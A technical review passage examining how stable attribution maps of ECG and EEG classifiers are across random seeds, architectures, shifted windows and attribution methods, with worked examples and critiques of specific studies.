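The University Medical Center Utrecht supplied 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. Each recording lasts ten seconds, but the networks received only a median beat, a single heartbeat that the ECG software produces by aligning and combining all the beats in the recording. This removes much of the noise and puts every heartbeat in the same position. Each input had eight leads at 500 samples a second.

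Arends and colleagues trained ten yes-or-no classifiers for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the seed among the ten. The diagnoses included normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, unusually slow and fast heartbeats, and left and right bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal reaches one side of the heart late. All 90 networks had the same design, with 22 convolutional layers, and were trained on the same 871,273 ECGs. The maps came from 1,351 ECGs of 250 patients who were not in the training data.

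Weak classifiers are unlikely to explain any disagreement, because the average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. Results were least convincing for slow heartbeats, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.64, compared with above 0.85 for the other eight diagnoses. This area drops when a classifier raises many false alarms. The weaker result is not surprising, because a single beat does not show the time until the next one, so the network has to estimate the rate from the beat's shape.

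SmoothGrad had the highest agreement between seeds, with an average correlation of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Guided GradCAM had the lowest, with an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.28. GradCAM produces a coarse map by scoring the time steps of a late layer of the network, and Guided GradCAM combines this map with a modified gradient at the input. Agreement varied most for plain GradCAM, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so some pairs of maps agreed well and others hardly at all.

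The diagnosis made less difference than the method. Averaged over all methods, the correlation ranged from 0.54 for low voltage and for an enlarged left ventricle to 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers. Normal rhythm, which might seem the easiest case, came out at 0.57. (The paper also gives an overall average of 0.52, which is hard to square with nine diagnoses that all average at least 0.54.)

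If each map is the sum of a pattern that all ten networks share and a pattern specific to one seed, the correlation between two maps equals the shared pattern's fraction of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 would then mean that half of the variance in any single map is specific to its seed. The correlation does not show whether two maps have the same peak with different noise around it or whether the peak itself has moved by a few tens of milliseconds, and only a moved peak would change what a cardiologist concludes.

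Most of the conditions favoured agreement between maps. Few researchers have 870,000 training examples, and raw ten-second recordings would have added differences in beat timing. However, comparing maps point by point at 2 ms intervals is a strict test. The training data stayed the same throughout, so the study isolates the effect of the seed and doesn't estimate how maps vary between folds.

Arends and colleagues treat disagreement between seeds as evidence against the attribution methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent networks should get the same map. But equally good test scores do not make networks equivalent. One network may recognise left bundle branch block mainly from the main deflection, and another mainly from the wave after it. Arends and colleagues also suggest that different starting weights probably lead to different but equally valid internal representations.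 If so, the correlations don't show that the maps misdescribe the networks. They do show that a single network is a poor basis for a claim about the heart, which is a serious problem.

### Comparing methods, scrambling weights and damaging inputs

The same study compared the 12 attribution methods with one another on the same network and heartbeat, after smoothing each map over 31 samples (62 ms). Methods with similar mathematics tended to agree. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and their relatives, which all measure change from a baseline, mostly agreed with one another. Correlations within this group ranged from 0.34, for a variant of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, to 0.96, for two variants of integrated gradients. Saliency maps agreed best with SmoothGrad, which also uses plain gradients. Gradient times input correlated with neither, but agreed moderately with the baseline methods.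 Correlations between families were all low, even after smoothing.

To test whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, Arends and colleagues took a single network trained to detect atrial fibrillation and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. Within the first three steps, the correlation with the original map dropped for every method, at about the same rate as the network's accuracy. For most methods it ended near zero. This suggests that the correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 between seeds are not due to the network's design alone, because an untrained network of the same design does not reproduce the map.

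The correlation never reached zero for saliency, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation (the modified gradient in Guided GradCAM), so some of what their maps show must come from the network's design or from the recording. Plain saliency maps use absolute values, so they can correlate whenever both networks respond more strongly to the same part of the beat, even if they respond in opposite directions. The same effect may explain part of SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.82 between seeds. Measuring how much would require comparing randomised networks with one another or, better, comparing networks trained on shuffled diagnoses.

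In the last experiment, Arends and colleagues altered the points in the heartbeat that each method ranked highest. They replaced the top 1% with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus random noise, ran the classifier again, and continued in 30 steps until they had altered 30% of the input. The area under the ROC curve fell to about 0.50, or chance level, for SmoothGrad. It fell to 0.65 for saliency, gradient times input and the Shapley variant of DeepLIFT, and to about 0.75 for most other methods. It was still 0.92 for GradCAM, so altering 30% of a heartbeat does not in itself ruin the classification.

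SmoothGrad thus comes out best for agreement between seeds and for finding points whose alteration hurts the classifier, but it is among the three methods that fail the test with random weights. The results are easier to reconcile once one looks at what the added noise does. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to point $i$, adding independent noise of standard deviation $s$ to a set of points changes the output by an amount whose variance is approximately

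$$s^2\sum_i g_i^2.$$

Choosing the points with the largest absolute derivatives makes this sum as large as possible. A saliency map ranks points by their absolute derivatives, so the noise gives gradient methods an advantage that has little to do with where the diagnostic information lies. The interpolation does not favour them in the same way, but the experiment combines it with the noise.

### Two neighbouring samples

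Retraining can change a map without changing any predictions if two inputs carry the same information. Neighbouring ECG samples are 2 ms apart, and the signal hardly changes in that time. For example, a linear classifier might take two such samples, both equal to 1 in some recording, and output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The maps below use gradient times input, so each sample's score is its term in the sum.

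| Weights | Output | Map | Sum of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The classifiers give the same output for every recording as long as the two samples are equal, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. Their maps differ completely, but each map is correct for its own classifier.

The seed decides which classifier the researcher gets, because it sets the starting weights and the data determine only the sum of the final weights. In gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to its input. The inputs are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If the right output requires weights that add up to 1, training from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and training from (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). A penalty on the squared weights, which many training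 procedures include, would pull both results towards (0.5, 0.5), because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on the absolute weights would not, since all three rows of the table have the same total.

Real samples are not exactly equal, and then the training data also influence the split. *The Attribution Impossibility* works this out for a linear model with two inputs that have unit variance and correlation ρ. With $n$ training examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated weights satisfy

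$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

The same algebra gives a variance of $2\sigma^2/(n(1+\rho))$ for the sum of the weights. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the difference is 199 times that of the sum, so the difference fluctuates about 14 times as much as the sum from one training set to the next.

Scores summed over a correlated stretch can be stable even when the scores of single points are not. For example, a window of 250 samples might consist of 25 stretches, each with ten nearly identical samples. Two networks might assign the same total score to each stretch, but each place the whole total on one randomly chosen sample in that stretch. If the totals vary from stretch to stretch with a standard deviation equal to their mean, the two maps correlate at only about 0.05 point by point, but at 1 after summing over stretches. Real networks are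 less extreme, but a map that looks like noise at 2 ms may still be consistent at 20 ms. Smoothing a map has a similar effect to summing, which is one reason to think the higher correlations after smoothing reflect real agreement.

The scores have to keep their signs when they are summed. Weights of (2, −1) also give an output of 1 and a map that adds up to 1, but the absolute scores add up to 3. A researcher who takes absolute values before summing brings back the variation that the sum was supposed to remove. Scores can also change sign between runs of an EEG model, so the order of these two steps matters in practice.

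Summing also doesn't help when the duplicated information lies far apart. Left bundle branch block widens the main deflection of the heartbeat and usually makes the T wave that follows point in the opposite direction. A network could rely on either change, and no 20 ms stretch includes both, so even the totals can change with the seed.

### A theorem about rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns the example with two samples into a general result. It concerns rankings of features by importance, and it defines three properties that one might want such a ranking to have:

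- The ranking is faithful if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution is higher for j.
- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose one model scores sample 1 higher and another scores sample 2 higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say sample 1. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores sample 2 higher. The paper includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

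Put like this, the theorem is close to a truism, and the paper more or less says so when it compares the result with Arrow's theorem on voting. It is harder to establish when training produces models that disagree, and for that the paper uses a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally good model with their scores swapped. If the training procedure has no built-in preference between the features, it is equally likely to produce either model, so either feature is equally likely to rank higher.

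The symmetry argument assumes that swapping two inputs turns one permitted model into another. This assumption fails for convolutional networks on raw signals, because they apply the same filter at every moment and so cannot freely swap sample 37 with sample 38 while leaving the rest alone. Two retrained convolutional networks may still order the samples differently, and the theorem applies if they do, but the symmetry argument does not prove that this will happen half the time.

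Two highly correlated features can still keep a stable order of importance. The paper's 50 models, each made of decision trees, were trained on 30 features from 569 breast tumour samples. Worst perimeter and worst area, which correlate at 0.98 and are about equally important, reversed their order in 48% of cases. Mean area and the mean number of concave points correlate at 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order reversed in 2% of cases. In a dataset on loans, all three pairs of correlated features kept their order.

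How similar the importance has to be can be expressed in a formula. Let the difference between two features' scores have mean Δ and standard deviation σ across retrained models. If the differences are roughly normal, a new model reverses the average order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the mean difference equals the standard deviation, this comes to 16%. Over 1,325 pairs of features from six datasets, the formula did well except for the closest pairs. With |Δ|/σ between 0.5 and 1, it predicted 22.7% reversals and the models produced 22.9%. Below 0.5, it predicted 40% and they produced 18%. A researcher with ten retrained networks could use the formula to compare two stretches of a recording, such as 280 to 320 ms and 380 to 420 ms, though ten networks give only a rough estimate of σ.

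The figures for tumours come from the experiment that fixed the test set. This lowered the share of unstable pairs, those that more than 10% of the models reversed, from 37% to 23%. The paper therefore attributes about 63% of the instability to the models and the rest to the changing test set. This split is approximate because fixing the test set also fixed the training examples.

Small neural networks were less stable than the trees on the same data, with 380 of 435 pairs unstable. Some of this instability could have come from the attribution method, which approximates Shapley values by random sampling. But when the calculation was repeated 20 times on a single network, only 47 pairs were unstable, and using 200 background samples instead of 50 reduced that to 18. Most of the instability therefore came from retraining.

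All of this concerns one overall score per feature in tables of measurements. The paper's closest example to a time series is a simulation with five signals in which each value depends on the one before. The simulation turned them into 30 features, such as rolling averages, and trained 50 tree models. One signal and its five-point average correlated at 0.996, and their importance ranking reversed in about half of all comparisons between two models. But only 8 of 30 pairs of features from the same signal were unstable. Pairs from different signals changed places slightly more often, in 13% to 14% of comparisons on average, against 9% for pairs from the same signal. So shared information is one cause of unstable rankings, but two unrelated features can also change places if they matter about equally.

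In another of the paper's simulations, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when the two classes were the same size, 19 when one class was three times as large as the other, and all 20 when it was five times as large. Models can learn to recognise a small class in more ways. P300 experiments make targets rare on purpose, so their maps may be less stable than the total number of trials suggests.

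The theorem rules out less than its name implies for someone reading a map of brain activity. A claim that the attribution peaks around 300 ms requires the stretch around 300 ms to rank above those around 200 and 400 ms, but it doesn't require an order between 298 and 302 ms. The three stretches may differ enough in importance for their order to survive retraining. In the paper's simulated data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, models reversed pairs within a group 48% of the time but pairs from different groups less than 2% of the time. Allowing ties within a group makes the ranking incomplete but keeps the part that can be reproduced.

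### New training data

A study that varies only the seed cannot measure the effect of new training data. On the breast tumour data, training the tree models without random subsampling was deterministic, so 50 seeds gave 50 identical feature rankings. But across 50 models trained with one fixed seed, each on a different random 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features were unstable.

That is fewer than the 67 unstable pairs that appeared when all models were trained on the same rows and the randomness came from subsampling during training. The average Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.46 with different rows and 0.39 with the same rows, so for these models the two kinds of change altered the rankings by similar amounts. Any two of the 80% samples share about 80% of their rows, so rankings from entirely separate samples would presumably have agreed less. These models were also trees trained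 on a table of 30 measurements, so the results may not apply to a network trained on raw recordings.

An earlier result from brain images is more encouraging. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (2021), Abrol, Fu and colleagues trained networks on 3D MRI scans from 12,314 people to predict sex and age group, ten classes in all. They randomly split the people into training, validation and test sets 20 times, with 10,000 people for training each time. The networks classified about 58% of test subjects correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

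For each of the 20 runs, Abrol and colleagues computed how much of the total relevance fell in each region of a standard brain atlas. They did this using both gradients and occlusion, which masks one part of the brain at a time. For most regions, the 20 values lay within a narrow range, apart from a few outlying runs. The paper's correlation of 0.92 is between the average regional scores from gradients and those from occlusion, not between runs.

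Several features of the design favour stability. The scores cover whole regions, so they are unaffected by how a network distributes relevance among neighbouring points within a region. They are also averaged over people, which removes much of the variation between individual maps. Every training set contained 10,000 of the 12,314 people, so any two runs shared about 81% of their training data. A region's share of the relevance may also depend partly on its size, which is the same in every run. Training networks on shuffled labels would show how much of the consistency comes from anatomy alone.

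Still, the contrast with the ECG results is consistent with the two-sample example. Arends and colleagues compared individual maps point by point and found moderate agreement between seeds but little between families of methods. Abrol and colleagues compared regional averages and found consistency both between runs and between families of methods, even though the training data changed from run to run. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that summing and averaging explain the gap. Anyone with the ECG maps could test this directly with little work by adding up the scores within the P wave, the main deflection and the T wave, then recalculating the correlations between seeds.

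For raw time series, the most useful experiment would train networks with several seeds in every fold and compare their maps on one set of trials that none of them had seen. If maps from different folds agree as well as maps from different seeds within a fold, changing the training data adds little instability. Researchers have correlated maps between folds for resting-state EEG, but those recordings contain no event to align the windows to. The effect of changing the training data may well depend on how much there is. Leaving out a fifth of 870,000 heartbeats should hardly matter, but with 15 participants a fold can remove three people, one of whom may have an unusually strong response.

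### A different architecture

Switching to a different network architecture is a larger change than retraining with a new seed, so there is less reason to expect the maps to agree. The class-averaged maps in *Beyond Accuracy* come from EEGNet, which has about 3,400 parameters, and five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on unlabelled EEG and then trained on a particular task. The largest, REVE, has 69 million parameters. All six networks used the same participant splits for training and testing.

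On a task in which people imagined moving their left or right hand, most networks gave high scores to electrodes over the motor cortex, as expected. EEGNet and two of the foundation models, LaBraM and NeuroRVQ, also gave high scores to electrodes at the front of the head, which suggests they picked up eye movements. REVE and another model, CBraMod, did not. This difference could not be inferred from accuracy. REVE was the most accurate network, at 83%, CBraMod was one of the two least accurate, at 75%, and the three that may have used eye movements were in between. On seizure recordings, only CBraMod's map concentrated on the temporal electrodes, at the sides of the head, and the other maps were diffuse.

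Some of these contrasts could come from the attribution method. Most of the foundation models' maps used a version of LRP adapted to transformers, the type of network these models are built on. That version was numerically unstable for BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ, so their maps used gradient times input instead. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse, but the method may not be the reason, since NeuroRVQ's maps were sharply focused under the same method. Another reason could be BrainOmni's design. It combines the electrodes into 16 hidden signals before most of its processing, so relevance must be traced back through that mixture. It also rounds its internal values to a fixed set of codes, and gradients do not pass properly through that step. The networks also differed in how they filtered the recordings.

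The paper also set groups of electrodes to zero, as a check that does not depend on attribution. In telling open eyes from closed eyes, BrainOmni had one of the two diffuse maps, yet it lost 25.8 percentage points of accuracy when the electrodes expected to matter were zeroed, more than any other network. It also lost 13.2 points when electrodes expected to be irrelevant were zeroed, while most of the others lost fewer than 4. This could mean that BrainOmni depends on the whole scalp or that it handles zeros poorly. Averaged over eight tasks, it lost 12.0 points when the important electrodes were zeroed but 3.8 when they were removed altogether, which supports the second explanation.

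A difference between architectures, like a difference between people, means little unless it exceeds the difference between seeds. In the ECG study, changing only the seed lowered the typical correlation between maps of individual heartbeats to around 0.5. Averaging over a class should make the EEG maps more stable than that, but comparing them by eye cannot show whether REVE and LaBraM differ more than two training runs of REVE would.

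## Does a moment keep its importance when the window moves?

Unlike retraining, moving the window changes neither the network nor the recording. If one-second windows start every half second, each moment appears in two windows, in the second half of one and the first half of the next. If a spike has the highest score in the first window's map, one would expect it to score highly in the second map too, half a second closer to the start.

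Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, call this property consistency. They allow new surroundings to raise or lower the scores, as long as the moments shared by both windows keep their relative importance. Their formula doesn't quite capture this, because it counts two maps as inconsistent if the first scores higher than the second at one moment and lower at another. Two moments that score 3 and 1 in one map and 2 and 1.5 in the other therefore fail, although the same moment ranks first in both maps. The formula also misses some reversals, since scores of 3 and 2 in one map and 0 and 1 in the other pass. The experiments use Kendall's τ and the Pearson correlation, which suit the idea better.

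### Real data in a frame of noise

When a window slides along a real recording, new data enter at one end, and nobody knows how much the scores should change. Balestra and colleagues avoided this problem by surrounding real data with noise. They placed each single-channel recording in one channel of a four-channel frame that was five thirds as long as the recording. The recording sat at the start, middle or end of the channel, and random noise filled the rest of the frame. They trained each network on all three placements, then compared the maps of the same recording across placements, using only the scores for the real data.

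They did this for five datasets, including an ECG and two records of electricity demand, and for three kinds of network. An LSTM reads the input one time step at a time and carries a memory forward, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along it, and a transformer compares all time steps with one another. The attribution methods were integrated gradients, feature ablation (a form of occlusion) and feature permutation, which swaps values between recordings. For the ECG, the average Kendall's τ between placements was:

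| Attribution method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Feature ablation | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Feature permutation | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The other datasets gave similar results. Across all five, τ ranged from 0.48 to 0.95 for the LSTM, from −0.03 to 0.48 for the TCN and from −0.11 to 0.32 for the transformer.

The agreement between the LSTM's maps does not show that they are the ones to trust. Balestra and colleagues attribute this agreement to importance accumulating on the last time steps of the frame, and such a position effect can produce a high correlation by itself. If the score depended only on position and rose steadily from 1 to 100 over a frame of 100 steps, a recording of 60 steps would get scores of 1 to 60 at the start of the frame and 41 to 100 at the end. The scores would rise in the same way in both placements,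 so τ and the Pearson correlation would both be 1, although the maps would contain no information about the recording. If the scores instead formed a symmetrical hump in the middle of the frame, τ between the two placements would be −0.79.

The paper also reports recall, the share of real data points that the map places among the highest-scoring values in the frame. The real data make up 15% of the frame, so a random ranking would give a recall of about 0.15. For the LSTM with feature permutation on one of the electricity datasets, recall was 0.04 with the data at the start, even though τ averaged 0.94. For the transformer with feature ablation on the wine dataset, recall was 0.95 and τ was −0.11. So the LSTM's maps agreed with one another and missed the data, while the transformer's maps found the data but did not rank the points within it consistently. (The published recall values for the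 middle and end placements are identical in all 45 cases, which looks like a copying error, so only the start placement is safe to use.)

A low τ may also reflect changes among the unimportant points, because their order counts as much as that of the important ones. The Pearson correlation gives more weight to large scores, and for integrated gradients on the ECG it was 0.45 with the transformer and 0.19 with the TCN. The large scores therefore seem to have changed too, at least for the TCN.

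The great advantage of noise padding is that the noise contains nothing about the class. The evidence is the same in every placement, so a change in the map cannot come from the brain or heart. It may come from the noise, however. Balestra and colleagues do not say whether they kept the same noise when they moved the data, and new noise could change the map even if the data stayed put. Comparing frames that differ only in their noise would have shown how much. They also don't report the networks' accuracy, and there is little reason to expect consistent maps from a network that classifies poorly. Finally, a frame that is 85% noise is unlike a window of a real EEG recording, where the neighbouring seconds contain more brain activity, so these values of τ don't estimate what a sliding window would give.

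### What ties importance to position

For some networks, consistency follows from the mathematics. If shifting the recording never changes the output, the map should shift along with the recording, a property called equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove this for integrated gradients and for occlusion of single values, provided that the baseline looks the same after shifting, as a baseline of zeros does. For integrated gradients, the straight line from the baseline to the shifted recording is just a shifted copy of the original line, so the derivatives along it shift too. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure equivariance as

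$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{m=0}^{T-1}\cos\bigl(R(\mathrm{shift}_m x),\ \mathrm{shift}_m R(x)\bigr),$$

where R(x) is the map of recording x, $\mathrm{shift}_m$ moves a series by m samples and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape. They tested it on 1,000 ECG heartbeats of 187 samples each, using every possible circular shift. Their network treated the heartbeat as a loop and pooled its last layer over all positions, so its output could not depend on where the heartbeat began. Even so, feature permutation and Gradient Shap failed the test, because both use random baselines. Some of the inconsistency that Balestra and colleagues found with feature permutation may therefore come from the method.

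Few classifiers have this property. Many end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position and, as *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) points out, are not inherently shift invariant. When Crabbé and van der Schaar removed the pooling from their network and trained it on randomly shifted heartbeats, its predictions barely changed when the input was shifted, but its maps no longer shifted reliably with the signal. This can happen because a small change in a function can greatly change its derivative. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.01, but changes the derivative by up to 10.

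For the same reason, good accuracy on shifted data does not guarantee consistent maps. In *Importance attribution in neural networks by means of persistence landscapes* (2023), padding each heartbeat with zeros, split randomly between the start and end, lowered a network's accuracy only from 98.4% to 96.8%. The network could evidently classify heartbeats in different positions, but we can infer little about its gradients from that.

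The edges of the window matter even in the convolutional layers. A filter centred on the first sample needs values from before the window began, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that in image networks these zeros provide information about position, depending on the distance to the border. Samples near an edge also contribute to fewer filter outputs. With a filter 31 samples long, a sample in the middle of the window contributes to 31 outputs, but the first sample contributes to only 16. If the filter's weights are all equal and the network averages its outputs, the derivative at the first sample is about half that in the middle. This affects every sample within half a filter's length of an edge, so a filter half as long as the window affects half the samples.

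Transformers depend on position more directly. Attention alone does not use the order of its inputs, so designers usually add a position encoding, a set of numbers that differs by position, to each stretch of signal. The same 50 ms of EEG then produces different internal values at the start of the window than in the middle.

In an LSTM, early information passes through many memory updates. If each update keeps 95% of what was there, only about 8% remains after 50 updates, so early moments can have much less influence on the final output than late ones. But importance doesn't have to be concentrated at the end of the window. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) trained a bidirectional LSTM to detect attacks on a water treatment system, using ten-second windows. They moved the window one second at a time and computed a Shapley value for each second.

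In the nine attacks whose start or end Franco de la Peña and colleagues could examine, the importance moved through the window with the attack, forming a diagonal in the heat map. In one attack, the last window that the network flagged had attack data only in its first second, and only that second had a substantial score. They judged the pattern by eye, and ten steps is a short memory to test, but the result shows that importance in a recurrent network can follow an event to the far end of the window.

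Preprocessing can give the same moment different input values in different windows. Suppose a pipeline subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A sample 20 microvolts above the mean becomes 2 in a window with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. If an overlapping window has the same mean but includes a blink that raises the standard deviation to 40, the same sample becomes 0.5. If the gradient is unchanged, the sample's gradient-times-input score falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

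Some changes in importance are correct, so perfect consistency isn't the right target for every task. If a network reports an abnormal rhythm whenever the window contains at least one abnormal beat, a single abnormal beat has a Shapley value of 1. If the window moves and a second abnormal beat enters, each gets 0.5, because either would have been enough. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *CoLaX*, where they note that a heartbeat spike may mean one thing during exercise and another at rest. Their attribution method uses the whole sequence to choose which segments to score. On synthetic data in which the same pattern matters only in some contexts, it was on average 30% better than the best competing method at locating the points that mattered. A researcher can separate the effect of context from that of position by keeping the surrounding data similar while moving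 the window, or by using neutral padding as Balestra and colleagues did.

### Windows that start at no event

Position effects are easiest to mistake for physiology in resting-state EEG, where no stimulus gives the time points a meaning. In *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms*, Ramaiah, Nomani and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to distinguish 29 people with elevated depressive symptoms from 73 with few symptoms, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82. They cut the recordings into two-second windows starting one second apart and divided each window into 40 patches of 50 ms.

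The study used attention rollout to find out which moments mattered. This method combines the attention weights of successive layers into one score per patch. Averaged over windows, the scores were highest at 300–750 ms and 1,150–1,650 ms after the start of the window. The temporal profiles from different folds correlated at 0.74 on average. In an experiment with a stimulus, such a reproducible peak at 300 ms would look like a finding about the brain.

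Here it can't be one, at least not in the usual sense. Let $a_k(u)$ be the score at u milliseconds into window k, which starts at time $s_k$. One can split it into a part that depends on position, a part that belongs to the recorded moment, and a remainder that averages to zero at each position:

$$a_k(u) = p(u) + m(s_k+u) + e_k(u).$$

If windows start without regard to events, the moments that fall at 300 ms are a random sample of the recording, and so are those at 900 ms. Averaged over many windows, m is therefore the same for every u, and the temporal profile is the position effect p(u) plus a constant. No position has more depression-related brain activity on average than any other, so a peak in the profile must come from the network, the attribution method or the preprocessing.

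The overlap between the windows allows a stricter version of this argument. A moment 200 ms into one window is also 1,200 ms into the window before, and only the 1,200 ms position lies inside the intervals of high relevance. The two positions contain the same moments, except for those at the ends of a recording block or next to the 9% of windows that failed quality control. Brain activity at the shared moments therefore cannot explain why they scored higher at 1,200 ms than at 200 ms.

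A patch's importance can legitimately depend on how close it is to the window's edges. A patch in the middle has neighbours on both sides, which may help the network recognise a slow wave, so even an ideal classifier could rely less on the outermost patches. Quality control can also make the edges different. It keeps only windows without large artefacts, so a patch in the middle is at least most of a second from the nearest large artefact, while a patch at the edge may come immediately after a blink. Both effects belong in p(u) because they depend on where the researcher cut the recording.

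Two features of the network may have contributed to the profile. It learned a separate position encoding for each of the 40 patches, which could favour some positions by chance. Before learning to classify, it was also trained to fill in hidden runs of about three patches. Of the 38 possible runs of three, only one includes the first patch, while three include each patch in the middle, so the network may have had less training at the edges. Rescaling within windows can be ruled out, because Ramaiah and colleagues normalised each channel with statistics from the training participants.

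Agreement between folds does not count against this explanation, because all the networks had the same design and the same kind of pretraining, and their training sets overlapped heavily. If the folds also shared a seed, they started from the same position encodings. Profiles as smooth as these can also correlate fairly highly by chance. The explanation would be easy to test. If it is right, networks trained on shuffled symptom labels should still have an uneven temporal profile, perhaps with peaks in similar places.

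Ramaiah and colleagues take the two intervals as evidence that the network draws on the whole window rather than a single moment. This is a reasonable claim about the network, and they are careful not to call the intervals post-stimulus responses. They test the faithfulness of the channel scores by deleting channels, but report no such test for the time patches.

The map of a single window can still be useful. A burst of activity 400 ms into one window may well have influenced that window's prediction, even though the 400 ms position has no consistent meaning across windows. To check whether such scores follow the signal, one could subtract the average profile from every map and then correlate the remaining scores of neighbouring windows over the 20 patches they share. Without the subtraction, the position effect could raise or lower the correlation, as it did for the ramp and the hump in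 the frame of noise.

Channels do not have this problem, because the electrode Fz is in the same place in every window. The same is true of frequency, which is one reason to average resting-state maps over frequency rather than time. Ramaiah and colleagues scored the channels with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and randomly chosen training windows. The highest scores were at Fz, FCz, Cz, CPz and Pz, along the midline of the head. The channel rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.69 between folds (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.77) and a correlation of 0.63 between two recording sessions about an hour apart (interval 0.47 to 0.75).

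The intervals overlap too much to conclude that sessions changed the ranking more than folds did. The two figures also measure different things, because each fold has a new network and different test participants, whereas the researchers applied the networks from the first session to the second without retraining them. If they computed the maps in the same way, 0.63 reflects only the change in the recordings. Deleting the five highest-ranked channels lowered the predicted probability of elevated symptoms by 0.18 on average for correctly classified people in that group, compared with 0.06 for five random channels. So the channel ranking is moderately reproducible and gives some information about what the network uses. These results don't establish whether the ranking is also related to depression, since muscle activity and differences in signal strength between electrodes can be just as reproducible.

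## How much of the instability comes from the attribution method?

Changing only the attribution method can produce a very different map for the same network and recording. *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* (Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues, 2022) compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on several EEG networks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.93, depending on the dataset, class and network.

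Random sampling, as in LIME and sampled Shapley values, explains only some of this variation. Saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT use no sampling, but their results still vary because the methods define contribution differently, researchers choose different settings, and a tiny change in the recording can greatly change a gradient.

### Jagged gradients

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient with respect to the input is constant within each linear region and changes abruptly at the boundaries. A deep network has so many regions that two almost identical recordings often fall in different ones. Their gradient-based saliency maps can then differ even though their predictions are nearly the same.

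*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* shows how noisy a raw attribution map can look. In one three-second EEG recording from a drowsy driver, bursts of alpha rhythm (waves at about ten per second) were clearly visible, and the network gave "drowsy" a probability of 1.0. Yet the raw map from gradient times input showed no recognisable pattern. After the researchers discarded scores below a threshold and averaged over five samples (39 ms), the bursts stood out at four electrodes. Deleting the highlighted values, 28% of the recording, lowered the probability of "drowsy" to 0.28. But the researchers set the threshold by hand, which makes it easy to choose one that produces the map they hoped to see.

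SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging over noisy copies of the recording. With 50 copies, the random error is about a seventh of what it is with one. However, many versions average absolute derivatives, which gives irrelevant time points a steady positive score. This background may be quite reproducible, which could be one reason SmoothGrad agreed so well between seeds in the ECG study by Arends and colleagues. With stronger added noise, the map also shows the network's average sensitivity over a wide neighbourhood rather than its sensitivity at this recording.

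### What counts as no signal

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT usually use an all-zero baseline, whereas Shapley value methods often replace missing channels with values from other recordings. Suppose one electrode adds 5 to the class score in the current trial, 4 in an average recording and 0 when the signal is flat. A second electrode adds 3 in the current trial and 0 in the other two cases. The electrodes score 5 and 3 relative to a flat signal, but 1 and 3 relative to an average recording, so their ranking reverses.

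If a network processes each electrode separately and adds up the results, its output is $f(x)=\sum_i h_i(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the signal at electrode $i$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, summed over time, give electrode $i$ a score of $h_i(x_i)-h_i(0)$. Its Shapley value is $h_i(x_i)-\bar h_i$, where $\bar h_i$ is the average of $h_i$ over the replacement recordings. The two scores differ by $\bar h_i-h_i(0)$, which is the same in every trial.

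Kawai and colleagues proposed a correction that relies on this constancy. They measured the difference between the two methods on ten recordings and added it to the integrated gradients of all the others. For networks that keep the electrodes separate, the correlation with Shapley values had ranged from 0.18 to 0.93, and the correction raised it to at least 0.96 with about 5% of the computation that Shapley values alone would have taken. For networks that mix the electrodes, the formula above no longer holds, and the corrected correlations were 0.74 to 0.92. However, the separate network was less accurate on 61-electrode recordings from people with and without alcoholism, classifying 69.5% correctly compared with 77.1% for the mixed one.

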